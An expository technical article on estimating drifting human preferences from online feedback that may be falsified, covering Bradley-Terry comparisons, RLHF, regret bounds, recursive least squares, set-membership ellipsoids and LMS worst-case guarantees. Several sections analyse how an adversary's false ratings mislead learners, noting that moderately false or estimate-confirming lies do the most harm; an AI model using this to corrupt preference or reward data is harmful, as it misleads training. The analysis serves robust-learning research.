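# Learning human preferences online when they drift and the feedback may be adversarial

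## Estimating changing preferences from feedback that may be false

Online preference learning uses feedback that arrives piece by piece to estimate what a person or group wants. A system shows one or more outcomes, such as film recommendations or answers to a question. Someone rates an outcome or picks the better of two, and the system revises its estimate before showing the next. Recommender systems and search engines work this way, and developers of language models now train and update their models on similar feedback.

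People's needs and tastes change, and their feedback may be deliberately false, but much of the classical theory assumes fixed preferences and honest answers with some random error. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) lists click fraud, fake ratings and malicious users among the sources of manipulated feedback. ("Bandits" are learning problems in which the learner sees feedback only on the options it chose.) The faster a method reacts to new answers, the better it follows real changes, but the more easily false answers mislead it. Researchers study how well one method can handle both problems while keeping its error within known limits even in the worst case.

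### Rewards and comparisons

The usual starting point is a linear reward. A vector φ(x,a) lists the features of outcome a in situation x, and the reward is

r(x,a) = ⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩,

the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The vector of weights, θ, is the preference parameter: it expresses how much the person values each feature. The system knows the features and has to estimate θ. Linearity is less restrictive than it looks, because the features can themselves come from a neural network. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, motivate their linear analysis by reward models that take the last hidden layer of a language model as the feature vector.

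A rating measures the reward directly, with some error. A comparison gives only the winner. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the two by making the chance of winning depend on the difference in reward:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Two outcomes with equal rewards each have an even chance of being preferred, and an outcome whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance. Only the difference in rewards matters, so comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to the rewards of all outcomes in the same situation (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

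Suppose an assistant is estimating the weights θ that a user puts on accuracy and brevity, and the true weights are (1.0, 0.5). The assistant offers two answers, one of which is a unit more accurate and a unit less brief. Their features differ by (1, −1) and their rewards by 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the user chooses the more accurate answer with probability σ(0.5), about 0.62. Later the weights swap to (0.5, 1.0), perhaps because the user now reads the answers on a phone, and that probability falls to σ(−0.5), about 0.38. The user's ranking has reversed, but a single comparison is weak evidence of the change because the user could easily choose either answer under either set of weights.

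The Bradley–Terry model also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models towards what people prefer. Chen and colleagues divide RLHF into four stages. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, and people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developers then fit a reward model, which predicts how much people will prefer an outcome, by finding the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable. Finally, they train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. In each round of online RLHF, the current language model produces new pairs of answers, people compare them, and the developers update both the reward model and the language model.

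Some developers keep training their models on feedback after deployment. In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, the coding-tool company Cursor described a process that can ship an updated model as often as every five hours, using rewards based on signals such as whether the user kept a suggested edit. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that learns from users' follow-up messages, which may show that an answer was wrong or didn't suit the user. This feedback is plentiful, but developers have much less control over who provides it than they do with paid raters.

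### Random error, drift and falsification

An answer can mislead the system for three different reasons, and Di and Gu keep them apart in one equation:

y_t = ⟨θ_t, a_t⟩ + ξ_t + c_t.

Here y_t is the rating in round t, a_t is the feature vector of the outcome shown, ξ_t is random error with mean zero, and c_t is the amount by which an adversary falsifies the rating. The preference parameter θ_t has a subscript because it can change from round to round.

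Random error is the mildest of these because it cancels over many answers. In the example, the more accurate answer loses 38% of comparisons even though the user still prefers accuracy and answers honestly. Errors from drift do not cancel, because old answers, though honest, reflect a θ that has since changed. Son and colleagues observe that methods which ignore drift treat it as noise and give outdated answers the same weight as recent ones. Errors from falsified answers may not cancel either, because the adversary chooses their direction.

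The standard measure of drift is the path length, the total distance that θ travels over T rounds:

P_T = ‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + ‖θ_3 − θ_2‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖.

*Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) uses path length for gradual drift and the number of changes for preferences that move in jumps. The swap in the example has a path length of about 0.71 whether it happens overnight or in 1,000 small steps along a straight line, but the number of changes is 1 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. *Second-Order Non-Stationary Online Learning for Regression* (Vaits, Moroshko and Crammer, 2013) also considers the sum of squared steps, which is 0.5 for the sudden swap and 0.0005 for the gradual one. None of these measures shows which weights moved. That matters if real drift is usually partial, as *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy,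 2026) argues. For example, a user who stops wanting concise answers still cares whether they are correct.

The corresponding limit on falsification is the corruption budget C. For ratings, C caps the sum of the sizes |c_t|. For comparisons, the adversary can only flip the winner, so C caps the number of flips. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) notes that the total size of the corruptions and their number are then the same. A guarantee stated in terms of C holds against every pattern of falsification within the budget, whether it comes from a hired attacker or from a strategic rater who misreports to pull the result towards a personal goal. Drift is also defined regardless of its causes, which may include the system's influence on its users.

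How much an adversary can do with a given budget depends heavily on when it must decide whether to falsify the feedback. A strong adversary decides after seeing the learner's choice and the true preference, while a weak adversary must decide before the learner chooses. Suppose an adversary wants to make the accurate answer's win rate over 1,000 comparisons look like 38% instead of 62%. A strong adversary needs to flip only about 245 of the comparisons that the accurate answer won. An adversary that flips at random without seeing the results would have to flip all 1,000.

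Di and Gu describe a further advantage that a strong adversary has over a weak one. Many algorithms choose options at random and then scale up the feedback on rarely chosen ones, so that their estimates are correct on average. If the system shows an option 1% of the time, its rating gets a weight of 100. A weak adversary falsifies that rating before knowing whether the option will be shown, so the large weight applies only one time in a hundred and gives no gain on average. A strong adversary can wait until the option is shown, and each unit of budget then shifts the estimate by 100.

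Di and Gu give two reasons why falsified feedback can't be treated as drift in which θ_t jumps for one round. First, the falsification can depend on which option the learner drew, so there may be no single weight vector, fixed before the draw, that reproduces it. Second, the learner's score depends on the true rewards. The second reason matters more for preference learning, because a system that tracked the falsified answers perfectly would be doing what the adversary wanted.

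### Regret and its benchmark

Regret is how much less true reward the learner gets than some benchmark. When the feedback consists of comparisons, Di and colleagues count both outcomes the learner shows toward its regret, so a poor outcome increases regret even if the learner showed it only for comparison.

Static regret compares the assistant's total reward with that of the best single choice for the whole period, while dynamic regret compares it with the total from the best choice at each moment. Suppose the assistant chooses for 1,000 rounds between an accurate answer with features (1, 0) and a brief one with features (0, 1), and the user's weights change from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1) halfway through. Always giving the accurate answer yields a reward of 1 per round and then 0.5, for a total of 750, and always giving the brief answer yields the same total. Switching at the halfway point yields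 1,000. An assistant that always gives the accurate answer therefore has a static regret of zero and a dynamic regret of 250, so static regret does not measure its failure to adapt to the drift.

Static regret is still useful when preferences may change arbitrarily. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, allow any sequence of comparison probabilities and measure regret against the item with the best average chance, over the whole period, of beating another item drawn at random. Even against this lenient benchmark, the lowest achievable regret from comparisons grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary bandits with direct rewards, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of items.

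Dynamic regret needs a limit on how far the benchmark may move. Vaits and colleagues show why with a short calculation. Compare the learner's prediction errors with those of any sequence of weight vectors u_1, u_2, … whatsoever, and for features x_t and rating y_t choose

u_t = x_t y_t / ‖x_t‖².

Then ⟨u_t, x_t⟩ equals y_t exactly, and the benchmark has zero error in every round on any data. Suppose the user scores the accurate answer 0.3 above the brief one, and next time 0.4 below it. With feature difference (1, −1), the vectors (0.15, −0.15) and (−0.2, 0.2) fit these scores exactly. But the user's preferences may not have changed, in which case the benchmark has fitted random error. It would fit lies equally well. The benchmark moved by about 0.5 in a single round to fit the second score, and a limit on path length would prevent it from moving that far every round.

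Guarantees for drifting problems therefore depend on the path length P_T. When the losses are convex and the learner sees the full loss function after each round, the best possible dynamic regret is of order √(T(1 + P_T)). *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) achieves the same rate even when the learner is also penalized for changing its decisions. If P_T stays bounded, the average regret per round tends to zero. If P_T grows in proportion to T, so does the bound, which then no longer ensures that average regret shrinks. For drifting linear rewards with feedback only on the chosen option, Wang and colleagues cite a lower bound of order d^(2/3) P_T^(1/3) T^(2/3), where d is the number of features. This bound also grows in proportion to T when P_T does. In the worst case, therefore, no algorithm can keep up with preferences that move a fixed distance every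 round.

### Why recursive least squares stops responding

The ordinary method for fitting weights to ratings is least squares, which picks the vector with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors over all past ratings. Recursive least squares gets the same answer without storing the past. It keeps an estimate w_t and a matrix Σ_t, and after each rating it computes

w_t = w_(t−1) + Σ_(t−1) x_t (y_t − ⟨x_t, w_(t−1)⟩) / (1 + x_tᵀ Σ_(t−1) x_t),

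Σ_t⁻¹ = Σ_(t−1)⁻¹ + x_t x_tᵀ.

The bracket in the first line is the prediction error, and the factor that multiplies it is the gain. Every rating adds to Σ⁻¹ and nothing subtracts from it, so Σ and the gain both shrink. With one feature that always equals 1 and a starting value of Σ_0 = 1, the gain in round t is exactly 1/(t + 1). After 5,000 ratings, a prediction error of 0.5 moves the estimate by about 0.0001.

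For a fixed θ this is the right behaviour, since the newest rating is no more informative than the others, and Vaits and colleagues note that static regret then grows only logarithmically in T. After a change it is a serious defect. Suppose the assistant has 5,000 ratings from a user with weights (1.0, 0.5), the weights swap, and the ratings cover the same mix of features before and after. Ignoring random error, the estimate is about (0.99, 0.51) after 100 new ratings and (0.92, 0.58) after 1,000. The two estimated weights become equal only when there are as many new ratings as old ones, so the more ratings the assistant had before the change, the longer this takes. Until then, it keeps preferring the long, accurate answer.

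The same thing happens in larger models. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy studied bandit algorithms that learn their features with a neural network and keep a matrix of accumulated evidence like Σ⁻¹. They simulated preference changes in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. Before the change, the model had learned some qualities well, such as helpfulness and factuality. On these qualities, its errors were largest for the users who cared most about them, and this persisted as training continued. Models without any online updates scored 0.480, below the 0.537 of random selection. The matrix does extra damage here because it also controls exploration. Once it holds enough evidence about a direction, the algorithm stops trying the answers that would expose the mistake. The preference changes were simulated, so the size of these effects may differ for real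 users, but the mechanism follows from the update rule.

A small gain does limit how far a false rating can move the estimate. In the one-feature case, after 5,000 ratings, a false rating that is off by 1 moves the estimate by only 0.0002. A constant gain of 0.05 would close half the gap within 14 ratings of a swap, but the same false rating would move the estimate 250 times as far.

### The estimate as a region

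A single estimate carries no indication of how wrong it might be. Many methods therefore keep an uncertainty ellipsoid, a region meant to contain the true θ:

E = {θ : (θ − θ̂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (θ − θ̂) ≤ 1}.

The centre θ̂ is the current estimate. The shape matrix S sets the size and orientation of the region. The half-lengths of the region's axes are the square roots of the eigenvalues of S. For example, if the centre is (1.0, 0.5) and S is diagonal with entries 0.04 and 0.01, the region extends 0.2 either side of the estimated weight on accuracy and 0.1 either side of the estimated weight on brevity.

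Least squares gives such a region with little extra computation, with S equal to Σ_t times the square of a radius β. When the ratings are honest and θ is fixed, a radius of order √d (up to logarithmic factors) is large enough for the region to contain θ with high probability. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that this radius is too small when ratings are falsified, and that earlier methods enlarged it by an amount proportional to C, which added a regret term of order C√T.

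Drift can also move θ outside the ellipsoid. The swapped weights (0.5, 1.0) give about 31 on the left-hand side of the inequality, where the limit is 1, so they lie well outside. Ordinary least squares shrinks the ellipsoid further with every rating. To keep a moving θ inside, the update has to enlarge the ellipsoid between ratings as well as shrink it after each one.

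## Bounding the preference parameter with an ellipsoid

Set-membership estimation finds a region that contains the moving θ without assuming how errors are distributed. It needs only a limit ε on the size of any rating error and a limit on how far θ can move between ratings. The estimate is the set of all weight vectors consistent with the ratings and these limits. If the limits are right, the set is certain to contain the true θ, whether the errors are accidental, biased or chosen by an adversary.

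The idea comes from control engineering. Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, wanted to track an evasive target, whose movements an observer has little reason to treat as random. The exact set of possible positions was usually impractical to calculate, so Schweppe calculated an ellipsoid that always contained the target's true position. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), who credit Witsenhausen with the underlying approach, derived a version that needs less calculation as observations arrive. Watkins (1995), in *Parameter Set Estimation of Time Varying Systems*, credits Fogel and Huang (1982) with first using such ellipsoids to estimate unknown parameters like θ.

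A rating y of an outcome with features x confines θ to the slab |y − xᵀθ| ≤ ε, the space between two parallel planes. The exact set of possible θ is the intersection of these slabs, and its number of faces tends to grow with the number of ratings. An ellipsoid is easier to store because, with d features, it takes d numbers for the centre and d(d + 1)/2 for the shape, however many ratings have come in.

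### One round of updating

Each round enlarges the ellipsoid to allow for drift and then uses the new rating to shrink it. Suppose that θ lies in an ellipsoid with centre c and shape matrix P, and that one round of drift lies in an ellipsoid centred on zero with shape Q. The new θ can be any point of the first ellipsoid plus any point of the second. These sums don't generally form an ellipsoid, but for every p > 0 they lie inside the one with centre c and shape

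P⁺ = (1 + 1/p)P + (1 + p)Q.

To see why, take any direction v. The sums extend a distance a + b from the centre, where a² = vᵀPv and b² = vᵀQv. The square of that distance is a² + b² + 2ab, and 2ab is at most a²/p + pb². Setting p = √(tr P / tr Q) gives the smallest trace, which is the sum of the squared half-lengths of the axes. Sanyal, Lee and colleagues use this criterion in *Global Optimal Attitude Estimation using Uncertainty Ellipsoids* to track the orientation of a rotating body. Watkins minimises the volume instead, which requires solving an eigenvalue problem and a polynomial equation of degree d + 1 in every round.

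The ellipsoid from the previous section has centre (1.0, 0.5) and half-lengths 0.2 for accuracy and 0.1 for brevity. If θ can move by up to 0.05 in any direction, the trace rule gives p ≈ 3.16 and new half-lengths of 0.251 and 0.154. The exact set extends 0.25 and 0.15 from the centre along the same axes, so the covering ellipsoid is only slightly too large.

After the rating, θ must satisfy two constraints:

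(θ − c)ᵀ(P⁺)⁻¹(θ − c) ≤ 1 and (y − xᵀθ)²/ε² ≤ 1.

Multiply the ellipsoid constraint by 1 − λ and the slab constraint by λ, for some λ between 0 and 1, and add them:

(1 − λ)(θ − c)ᵀ(P⁺)⁻¹(θ − c) + λ(y − xᵀθ)²/ε² ≤ 1.

Any θ that meets both constraints also meets this one, and for λ below 1 the points that meet it form an ellipsoid. Completing the square gives its centre c′ and shape P′:

M⁻¹ = (1 − λ)(P⁺)⁻¹ + (λ/ε²) x xᵀ,

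c′ = c + (λ/ε²) M x (y − xᵀc),

P′ = (1 − δ²)M, where δ² = λ(1 − λ)(y − xᵀc)² / ((1 − λ)ε² + λ xᵀP⁺x).

This update is close to recursive least squares, but the factor 1 − λ also reduces the weight of earlier evidence, so the gain does not have to shrink to zero. Bertsekas and Rhodes fix the weights in advance and track δ² separately, which lets them compute all the matrices before any observation arrives. Other methods choose λ after the rating arrives, to make the new ellipsoid as small as possible.

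Suppose the user now scores the accurate answer only 0.2 above the brief one, although the estimate predicted 0.5, and ε is 0.2. The enlarged ellipsoid allows differences from about 0.21 to 0.79 and the rating allows 0 to 0.4, so only 0.21 to 0.40 remains possible. With λ = 1/3, which is close to the best value, the centre moves to (0.89, 0.54) and the area falls by a third. The new ellipsoid allows differences from 0.14 to 0.54, so it readmits weights that the two constraints had excluded. Watkins readmits fewer by first trimming the slab to the part that meets the ellipsoid. In this example, the smallest ellipsoid that covers the remaining region then has 52% less area than the enlarged one.

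Some ratings cause no update. If the slab contains the whole ellipsoid, the rating has excluded nothing and the best λ is zero. The best λ can be zero even when the slab cuts a little off, because an ellipsoid that becomes narrower in one direction has to widen in the others to cover what is left. For a rating that exactly matches the prediction, Watkins's volume rule requires an update only if

ε < √(xᵀP⁺x / d).

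The quantity √(xᵀP⁺x) is the most that any θ in the ellipsoid can change the prediction. An error bound must therefore be below 71% of that amount with two features, and below 10% with 100 features.

Skipping such ratings saves computation but gives surprising ratings the most influence. In the example, a rating of 0.5, exactly as predicted, would have reduced the area by 0.3%, whereas the rating of 0.2 reduced it by a third. Giving surprising ratings more influence helps the system detect changes in a user's tastes. It also means that a lie has more influence the further it is from the prediction, up to the point where it is inconsistent with every point in the ellipsoid.

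### When nothing is left

With a single feature, the ellipsoid is an interval and both steps are exact. Suppose θ starts in [0, 1] and drifts by at most 0.05 per round, and each rating is within 0.2 of θ. Drift widens the interval to [−0.05, 1.05]. A rating of 0.9 means θ is between 0.7 and 1.1, which leaves [0.7, 1.05].

Drift widens this to [0.65, 1.10] before the next rating, which is 0.2. That rating allows only [0, 0.4], so no value of θ is left. At least one assumption must be false, but several explanations fit:

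- θ fell by at least 0.3 in one round, six times the drift limit.
- One of the two ratings was off by at least 0.45.
- Both ratings were off by 0.325, in opposite directions.

The two ratings contradict each other even without the starting interval, so the interval isn't the cause. We can't tell from the numbers whether the preference changed or a rating was false. The model could also be wrong, for instance if the user's reward isn't linear in the features.

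If the alarm goes off, something broke, but something can also break without setting it off. Suppose θ is 0.9 and the second rating is 0.46. The error of 0.44 is more than twice the limit, but the alarm doesn't go off because the interval [0.65, 0.66] remains. This interval looks extremely precise but excludes the true value. An adversary who can estimate the current interval can therefore do more harm with a moderately false rating than with a wildly false one.

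Watkins tested the alarm on a simulated system with two parameters and errors of at most 0.1. When one parameter jumped by 0.25, the set became empty in the same step. Slow change doesn't trigger this alarm if each step stays within the drift limit, so Watkins added a comparison with a reference ellipsoid, computed while the parameters were known to be constant. If the reference and current ellipsoids no longer overlap, the parameters must have moved. In a simulation where the parameters moved by 0.0005 and 0.001 per step, the ellipsoids stopped overlapping at step 99. The same comparison could show that a user's weights have changed over a year even if no weekly change exceeded the limit.

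After an alarm, the estimator needs a new starting point. Watkins's safest option is to reset to an ellipsoid large enough to contain any plausible θ, which restores the guarantee at once but discards what the estimator had learned. Projecting the old ellipsoid towards the new observation instead usually gives a smaller region, but that region may not contain the true θ. In preference learning, resetting also means that a single wild rating is enough to erase what the system had learned about a long-time user.

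### What tracking costs in precision

Every covering ellipsoid includes some weights that the evidence has ruled out, and this excess can build up because each round starts from the previous round's ellipsoid. Updates that take less computation add to the excess. The simplest way to allow for drift is to multiply every axis by the same factor, but that factor must be large enough for the shortest axis. If the half-lengths are 9 and 1 and drift can be as large as 1, both must double, to 18 and 2, although the exact set extends only 10 and 2. Watkins also tried adding the same length to every axis, which, for half-lengths of 9 and 1, gave a volume at most about 7% above the optimum over the range of drift limits tested.

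Casini, Garulli and Vicino, in *A recursive technique for tracking the feasible parameter set*, measured the total loss on a simulated system with ten parameters, five of which drifted. They ran it 100 times with 1,000 observations each and compared several kinds of region by the average uncertainty about a parameter:

| Method | Average uncertainty | Constraints kept | Optimisation problems per step |
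|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding ellipsoid | 0.418 | none | none |
| Box with selected constraints | 0.212 | 45 | 8.5 |
| Box with all active constraints | 0.208 | 269 | 22 |

The ellipsoid was about twice as loose as the best alternative. Part of that gap may come from the set-up, which favoured boxes. The drift limits formed a box, which the ellipsoid method first had to cover with an ellipsoid, and Casini and colleagues measured uncertainty by the smallest box around each region. Still, their own method gets within 2% of the benchmark while keeping a sixth of the constraints, so a system that can solve a few small optimisation problems per rating can avoid some of the ellipsoid's looseness.

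### Questionnaires that choose where to cut

Market researchers have applied the same geometry to human preferences. In choice-based conjoint analysis, they describe products by their features, ask people to choose between products, and estimate how much each person values each feature. These values, called "partworths", are the preference parameter θ. Since people answer few questions, each question has to be informative.

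Toubia and colleagues introduced a polyhedral questionnaire in 2004. It starts with a polyhedron of possible weights. Each time the respondent chooses between two products, the method cuts the polyhedron with a plane and discards the side inconsistent with the choice. The next question depends on what remains. A good question is balanced, meaning either answer seems about equally likely, and leaves a region about equally wide in all directions.

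The method assumes that people never answer wrongly. A single wrong answer discards the side that contains the true θ, and every later question refines the wrong side. If each answer is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, ten questions exclude the true θ in about 40% of cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, balanced questions make errors more likely, because people are least consistent when two options are about equally good. At the 62% rate of the introductory example, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is below 1%. The method also gives no sign that an error has occurred, because each question cuts through the current polyhedron and some of it remains whichever answer the person gives.

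Researchers have tried several fixes. Toubia and colleagues proposed a probabilistic version in 2007 that represents uncertainty as a mixture of polyhedra, but its computing time scales poorly with the number of questions. Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) allowed that a fraction of the answers might need to be reversed, which is similar to a corruption budget.

Sauré and Vielma, in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, replaced the hard cut with a probabilistic update, in which an answer makes some values of θ less likely but rules none out. They start from a normal distribution over θ, whose regions of high probability are ellipsoids, and assume that choices follow a logistic model. The updated distribution is no longer normal, so they replace it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. Computing these takes only one-dimensional integrals,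 however many features there are, because the answer depends on θ only through the difference in reward between the two products.

The logistic update is more cautious than a hard cut. Suppose the difference in reward has mean 0 and variance 1 before the question, and the person chooses the first product. A hard cut raises the mean to 0.80 and lowers the variance to 0.36, while the logistic update raises the mean to 0.41 and lowers the variance only to 0.83. With the logistic update, one wrong answer therefore does limited damage, which later answers can undo.

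Sauré and Vielma choose the question that should leave the smallest ellipsoid on average. They prove that this expected size depends only on the mean and variance of the difference in reward between the two products. Earlier researchers decided informally whether to favour balanced questions or a compact region, but this result gives the exact trade-off. It also lets an optimisation program find the best pair of products without checking every pair.

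In numerical experiments, the ellipsoidal questionnaire consistently left less uncertainty about θ than earlier geometric methods. Its estimates were closer to the true θ and better predicted choices outside the questionnaire. These advantages remained when the starting distribution had the wrong centre, and the program chose questions without noticeable delay. However, the method does not allow for drift during a questionnaire, and its ellipsoids are not guaranteed to contain θ. They describe where θ probably is if people answer as the logistic model predicts, which a strategic rater has no reason to do.

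### Choosing the limits

The guarantee of set-membership estimation depends on ε and the drift limit, whose true values the system doesn't know. Suppose θ is fixed at 0.5 and the errors are spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2. With ε = 0.2, the interval shrinks towards 0.5. With ε = 0.3, it never becomes smaller than [0.4, 0.6], however many ratings arrive. With ε = 0.15, a quarter of honest ratings exclude the true value of θ, and the interval eventually becomes empty.

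The danger is that the system treats a wrong interval as certain until an alarm occurs. For example, a rating of 0.68 with ε = 0.15 leaves [0.53, 0.83], which no longer contains the true value, 0.5. The next rating exposes the mistake only if it is below 0.38, which has a 20% chance.

When ε is exact, set-membership bounds can shrink faster than the error of least squares. In *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems*, Xu and Li (2024) studied random errors that sometimes come arbitrarily close to their limits. For a single rating per round with evenly spread errors, their bound on the width of the exact set shrinks in proportion to 1/T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Least-squares error shrinks as 1/√T, so four times as many ratings cut the set-membership bound to a quarter but the least-squares error only to a half. The set shrinks quickly because a rating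 that is too high by almost ε rules out nearly every lower value of θ. When each observation has several components, their general bound shrinks more slowly and can be worse than the least-squares rate. Their analysis assumes a fixed θ and sufficiently varied features, and they warn that the set may not shrink to a point if ε is too large.

Many kinds of error have no upper limit. Normally distributed errors are occasionally very large, and a person may press the wrong button. One response is to limit the errors jointly. Bertsekas and Rhodes showed that limiting a suitably weighted sum of the squared sizes of all errors and disturbances makes the set of possible values exactly an ellipsoid. Its centre is the estimate of the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving quantity with random errors. They considered separate limits at each moment more realistic for most applications,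 but a joint limit can allow an occasional large mistake.

Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, use a joint limit for random errors without a maximum size. For N single ratings whose errors have standard deviation σ, they keep every θ that satisfies

(1/N) Σ (y_t − x_tᵀθ)² ≤ σ²(1 + κ/√N)²,

where κ depends on how certain the guarantee must be. This region is an ellipsoid centred on the least-squares estimate. With enough variety in the features, it contains the true θ with the chosen probability and shrinks to it, but slowly. The proven bound on its radius falls as N^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many ratings, compared with four times for the least-squares error. For normal errors and 95% confidence, κ is about 3.7. After 10,000 ratings, the limit on the average squared error is still about 8% above σ², enough to admit weights whose predictions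 typically differ from the least-squares predictions by a quarter of σ.

In return, the region can reveal a wrong σ. If the assumed value is too small, the region eventually becomes empty, and if it is too large, the region may not shrink to a point. Brändle and colleagues simulated errors with a standard deviation 10% above the assumed value, and their region became empty as data accumulated. A faster-shrinking confidence region did not reveal the error, although it contained the true parameters in 93% of runs instead of the intended 95%. That shortfall is small, so detecting a slightly wrong σ may matter less than detecting a badly wrong one.

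The drift limit is harder to choose because preferences may change suddenly. The swap of weights in the introductory example moves θ by 0.71. A limit of 0.05 per round covers the swap if it is spread over at least 15 rounds. To cover an overnight swap, the limit would have to be 0.71 in every round, and the system would have to allow for a possible swap before each new rating. Old ratings would then be of very little use for estimating the current ranking. A small limit combined with an alarm and a reset keeps more precision in ordinary rounds, but this approach works only if the alarm detects the sudden change.

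Even correct error limits don't guarantee that the system will learn the user's true weights. Suppose a user has weights (1.0, 0.5) but rates every answer as if they were (0.9, 0.6). If both features stay between −1 and 1, no rating is off by more than 0.2. With ε = 0.2, the set always contains both vectors, and more ratings can't distinguish them. More generally, Brändle and colleagues note that if adversarial errors are a linear function of the features, the data look exactly like honest data from a different θ.

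The size of the exact set therefore limits how accurate any estimator can be. If two weight vectors a distance D apart both fit the ratings and the limits, any single estimate is at least D/2 from one of them. An estimate chosen from inside the set is never further from the truth than the set's diameter. The best achievable worst-case error is therefore within a factor of two of the diameter. *The sample complexity of worst-case identification of FIR linear systems* (Dahleh, Theodosopoulos and Tsitsiklis, 1993) states this result for systems whose output depends on a fixed number of recent inputs.

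## Estimators designed for the worst case

A set-membership region is guaranteed to contain θ only if rating errors and drift have known limits. Minimax estimators can work without those limits. They give a single estimate and bound its error in terms of how much the ratings were disturbed, whatever the pattern of disturbance. Control engineers bound the ratio of error to disturbance, which leads to H-infinity filtering, while learning theorists bound a difference, the regret, which leads to last-step minimax prediction.

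### The least-mean-squares rule

Widrow and Hoff introduced the least-mean-squares rule (LMS) in 1960. After each rating it moves the estimate along the feature vector, in proportion to the prediction error:

w_t = w_(t−1) + η(y_t − x_tᵀw_(t−1)) x_t.

The step size η is constant, so the gain never shrinks, and the rule needs no matrix. Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath showed in *H∞ Optimality Criteria for LMS and Backpropagation* that the rule is the exact solution to a worst-case (H∞) estimation problem. Engineers had long regarded it as an approximation to least squares that required less computation.

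Let v_t = y_t − x_tᵀθ be the disturbance in a rating, meaning everything that θ does not explain, including random error and falsification. Let p_t = x_tᵀθ − x_tᵀw_(t−1) be the error in predicting the true reward. The "energy" of a sequence is the sum of its squares. In the version that Azizan and Hassibi (2018) give in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, the estimator has to minimise the largest possible value of

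(‖θ − w_T‖² + η Σ p_t²) / (‖θ − w_0‖² + η Σ v_t²),

where an adversary chooses θ and every v_t. If η is at most 1/‖x_t‖² for every input, LMS keeps this ratio at or below 1, and no estimator that works from past ratings can guarantee less. The original theorem is for infinite sequences and leaves out the final error ‖θ − w_T‖².

The proof takes a few lines. Write e_t = y_t − x_tᵀw_(t−1) for the difference between the rating and the prediction. Then v_t = e_t − p_t and θ − w_t = (θ − w_(t−1)) − ηe_t x_t. Squaring both and combining them gives

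‖θ − w_(t−1)‖² + ηv_t² = ‖θ − w_t‖² + ηp_t² + η(1 − η‖x_t‖²)e_t².

The condition on η keeps the last term from being negative. In each round, then, the remaining error in the weights plus the prediction error can't exceed the earlier error in the weights plus the new disturbance. Adding up the rounds cancels the intermediate distances and leaves

Σ p_t² ≤ ‖θ − w_0‖²/η + Σ v_t².

To see why no estimator can do better, suppose every rating is exactly what w_0 predicts. The ratings may be honest, with θ = w_0, in which case the denominator is zero and any estimator that moves has an infinite ratio. But they may also be lies that hide a different θ. An estimator that stays at w_0 then makes an error as large as the lie in every round, so its ratio is exactly 1. Lies that confirm the current estimate are therefore among the most damaging.

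Suppose the assistant from the introductory example starts at (0.5, 1.0), while the user's true weights are (1.0, 0.5). Each rating scores the difference between two answers whose features differ by (1, −1). That vector has squared length 2, so η can be 0.5. The squared distance between the starting and true weights is 0.5, which contributes 0.5/η = 1 to the bound. If 20 of 1,000 ratings are off by 1 and the rest are exact, the total squared prediction error is at most 21, whichever 20 they are, and the root-mean-square error is at most 0.145.

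The bound depends on the energy of the lies, which is the sum of their squares, so a corruption budget C does more harm when the adversary concentrates it. Twenty lies of size 1 have an energy of 20, but two lies of size 10 have an energy of 200. If no lie can exceed B, the energy is at most BC, so a short rating scale limits the harm.

The theorem assumes a fixed θ, but the identity holds in each round separately. A jump in θ therefore adds to the bound only the resulting increase in ‖θ − w‖², divided by η. If the estimate is accurate when the weights swap, the swap adds 1, no matter how many ratings came before it.

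### Why least squares can amplify a disturbance

In a simple example, the only feature always equals 1, the true weight is 1 and the starting estimate is 0. The first 100 ratings are falsely 0 and all later ratings are honest. LMS and recursive least squares both make an error of 1 in each of the first 100 rounds. With η = 0.9, LMS then makes errors of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, for a total squared error of about 101. Recursive least squares, started with Σ_0 = 1, still has an error of 0.50 after 100 honest ratings. Its total squared error approaches 201, about twice the energy of the lies.

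Hassibi and colleagues computed the worst case for a single feature that randomly equals 1 or −1. The worst ratio for recursive least squares rose with the number of observations, while for LMS it stayed at 1. Much as in the example above, the most harmful disturbance for least squares opposed the true signal early on and then faded to zero. Early false feedback does the most damage because the gain is largest at the start and too small later to undo it.

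When errors are random and θ is fixed, least squares is far more accurate than LMS. Suppose both methods start at the true weight and ratings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 1,000 rounds, LMS with η = 0.9 accumulates an expected squared error of about 33, and least squares about 0.23. Reducing η to 0.05 lowers the LMS error to about 1. The theorem still holds, but the bound multiplies the starting error by 20 instead of 1.1, and the estimate takes longer to recover when θ changes.

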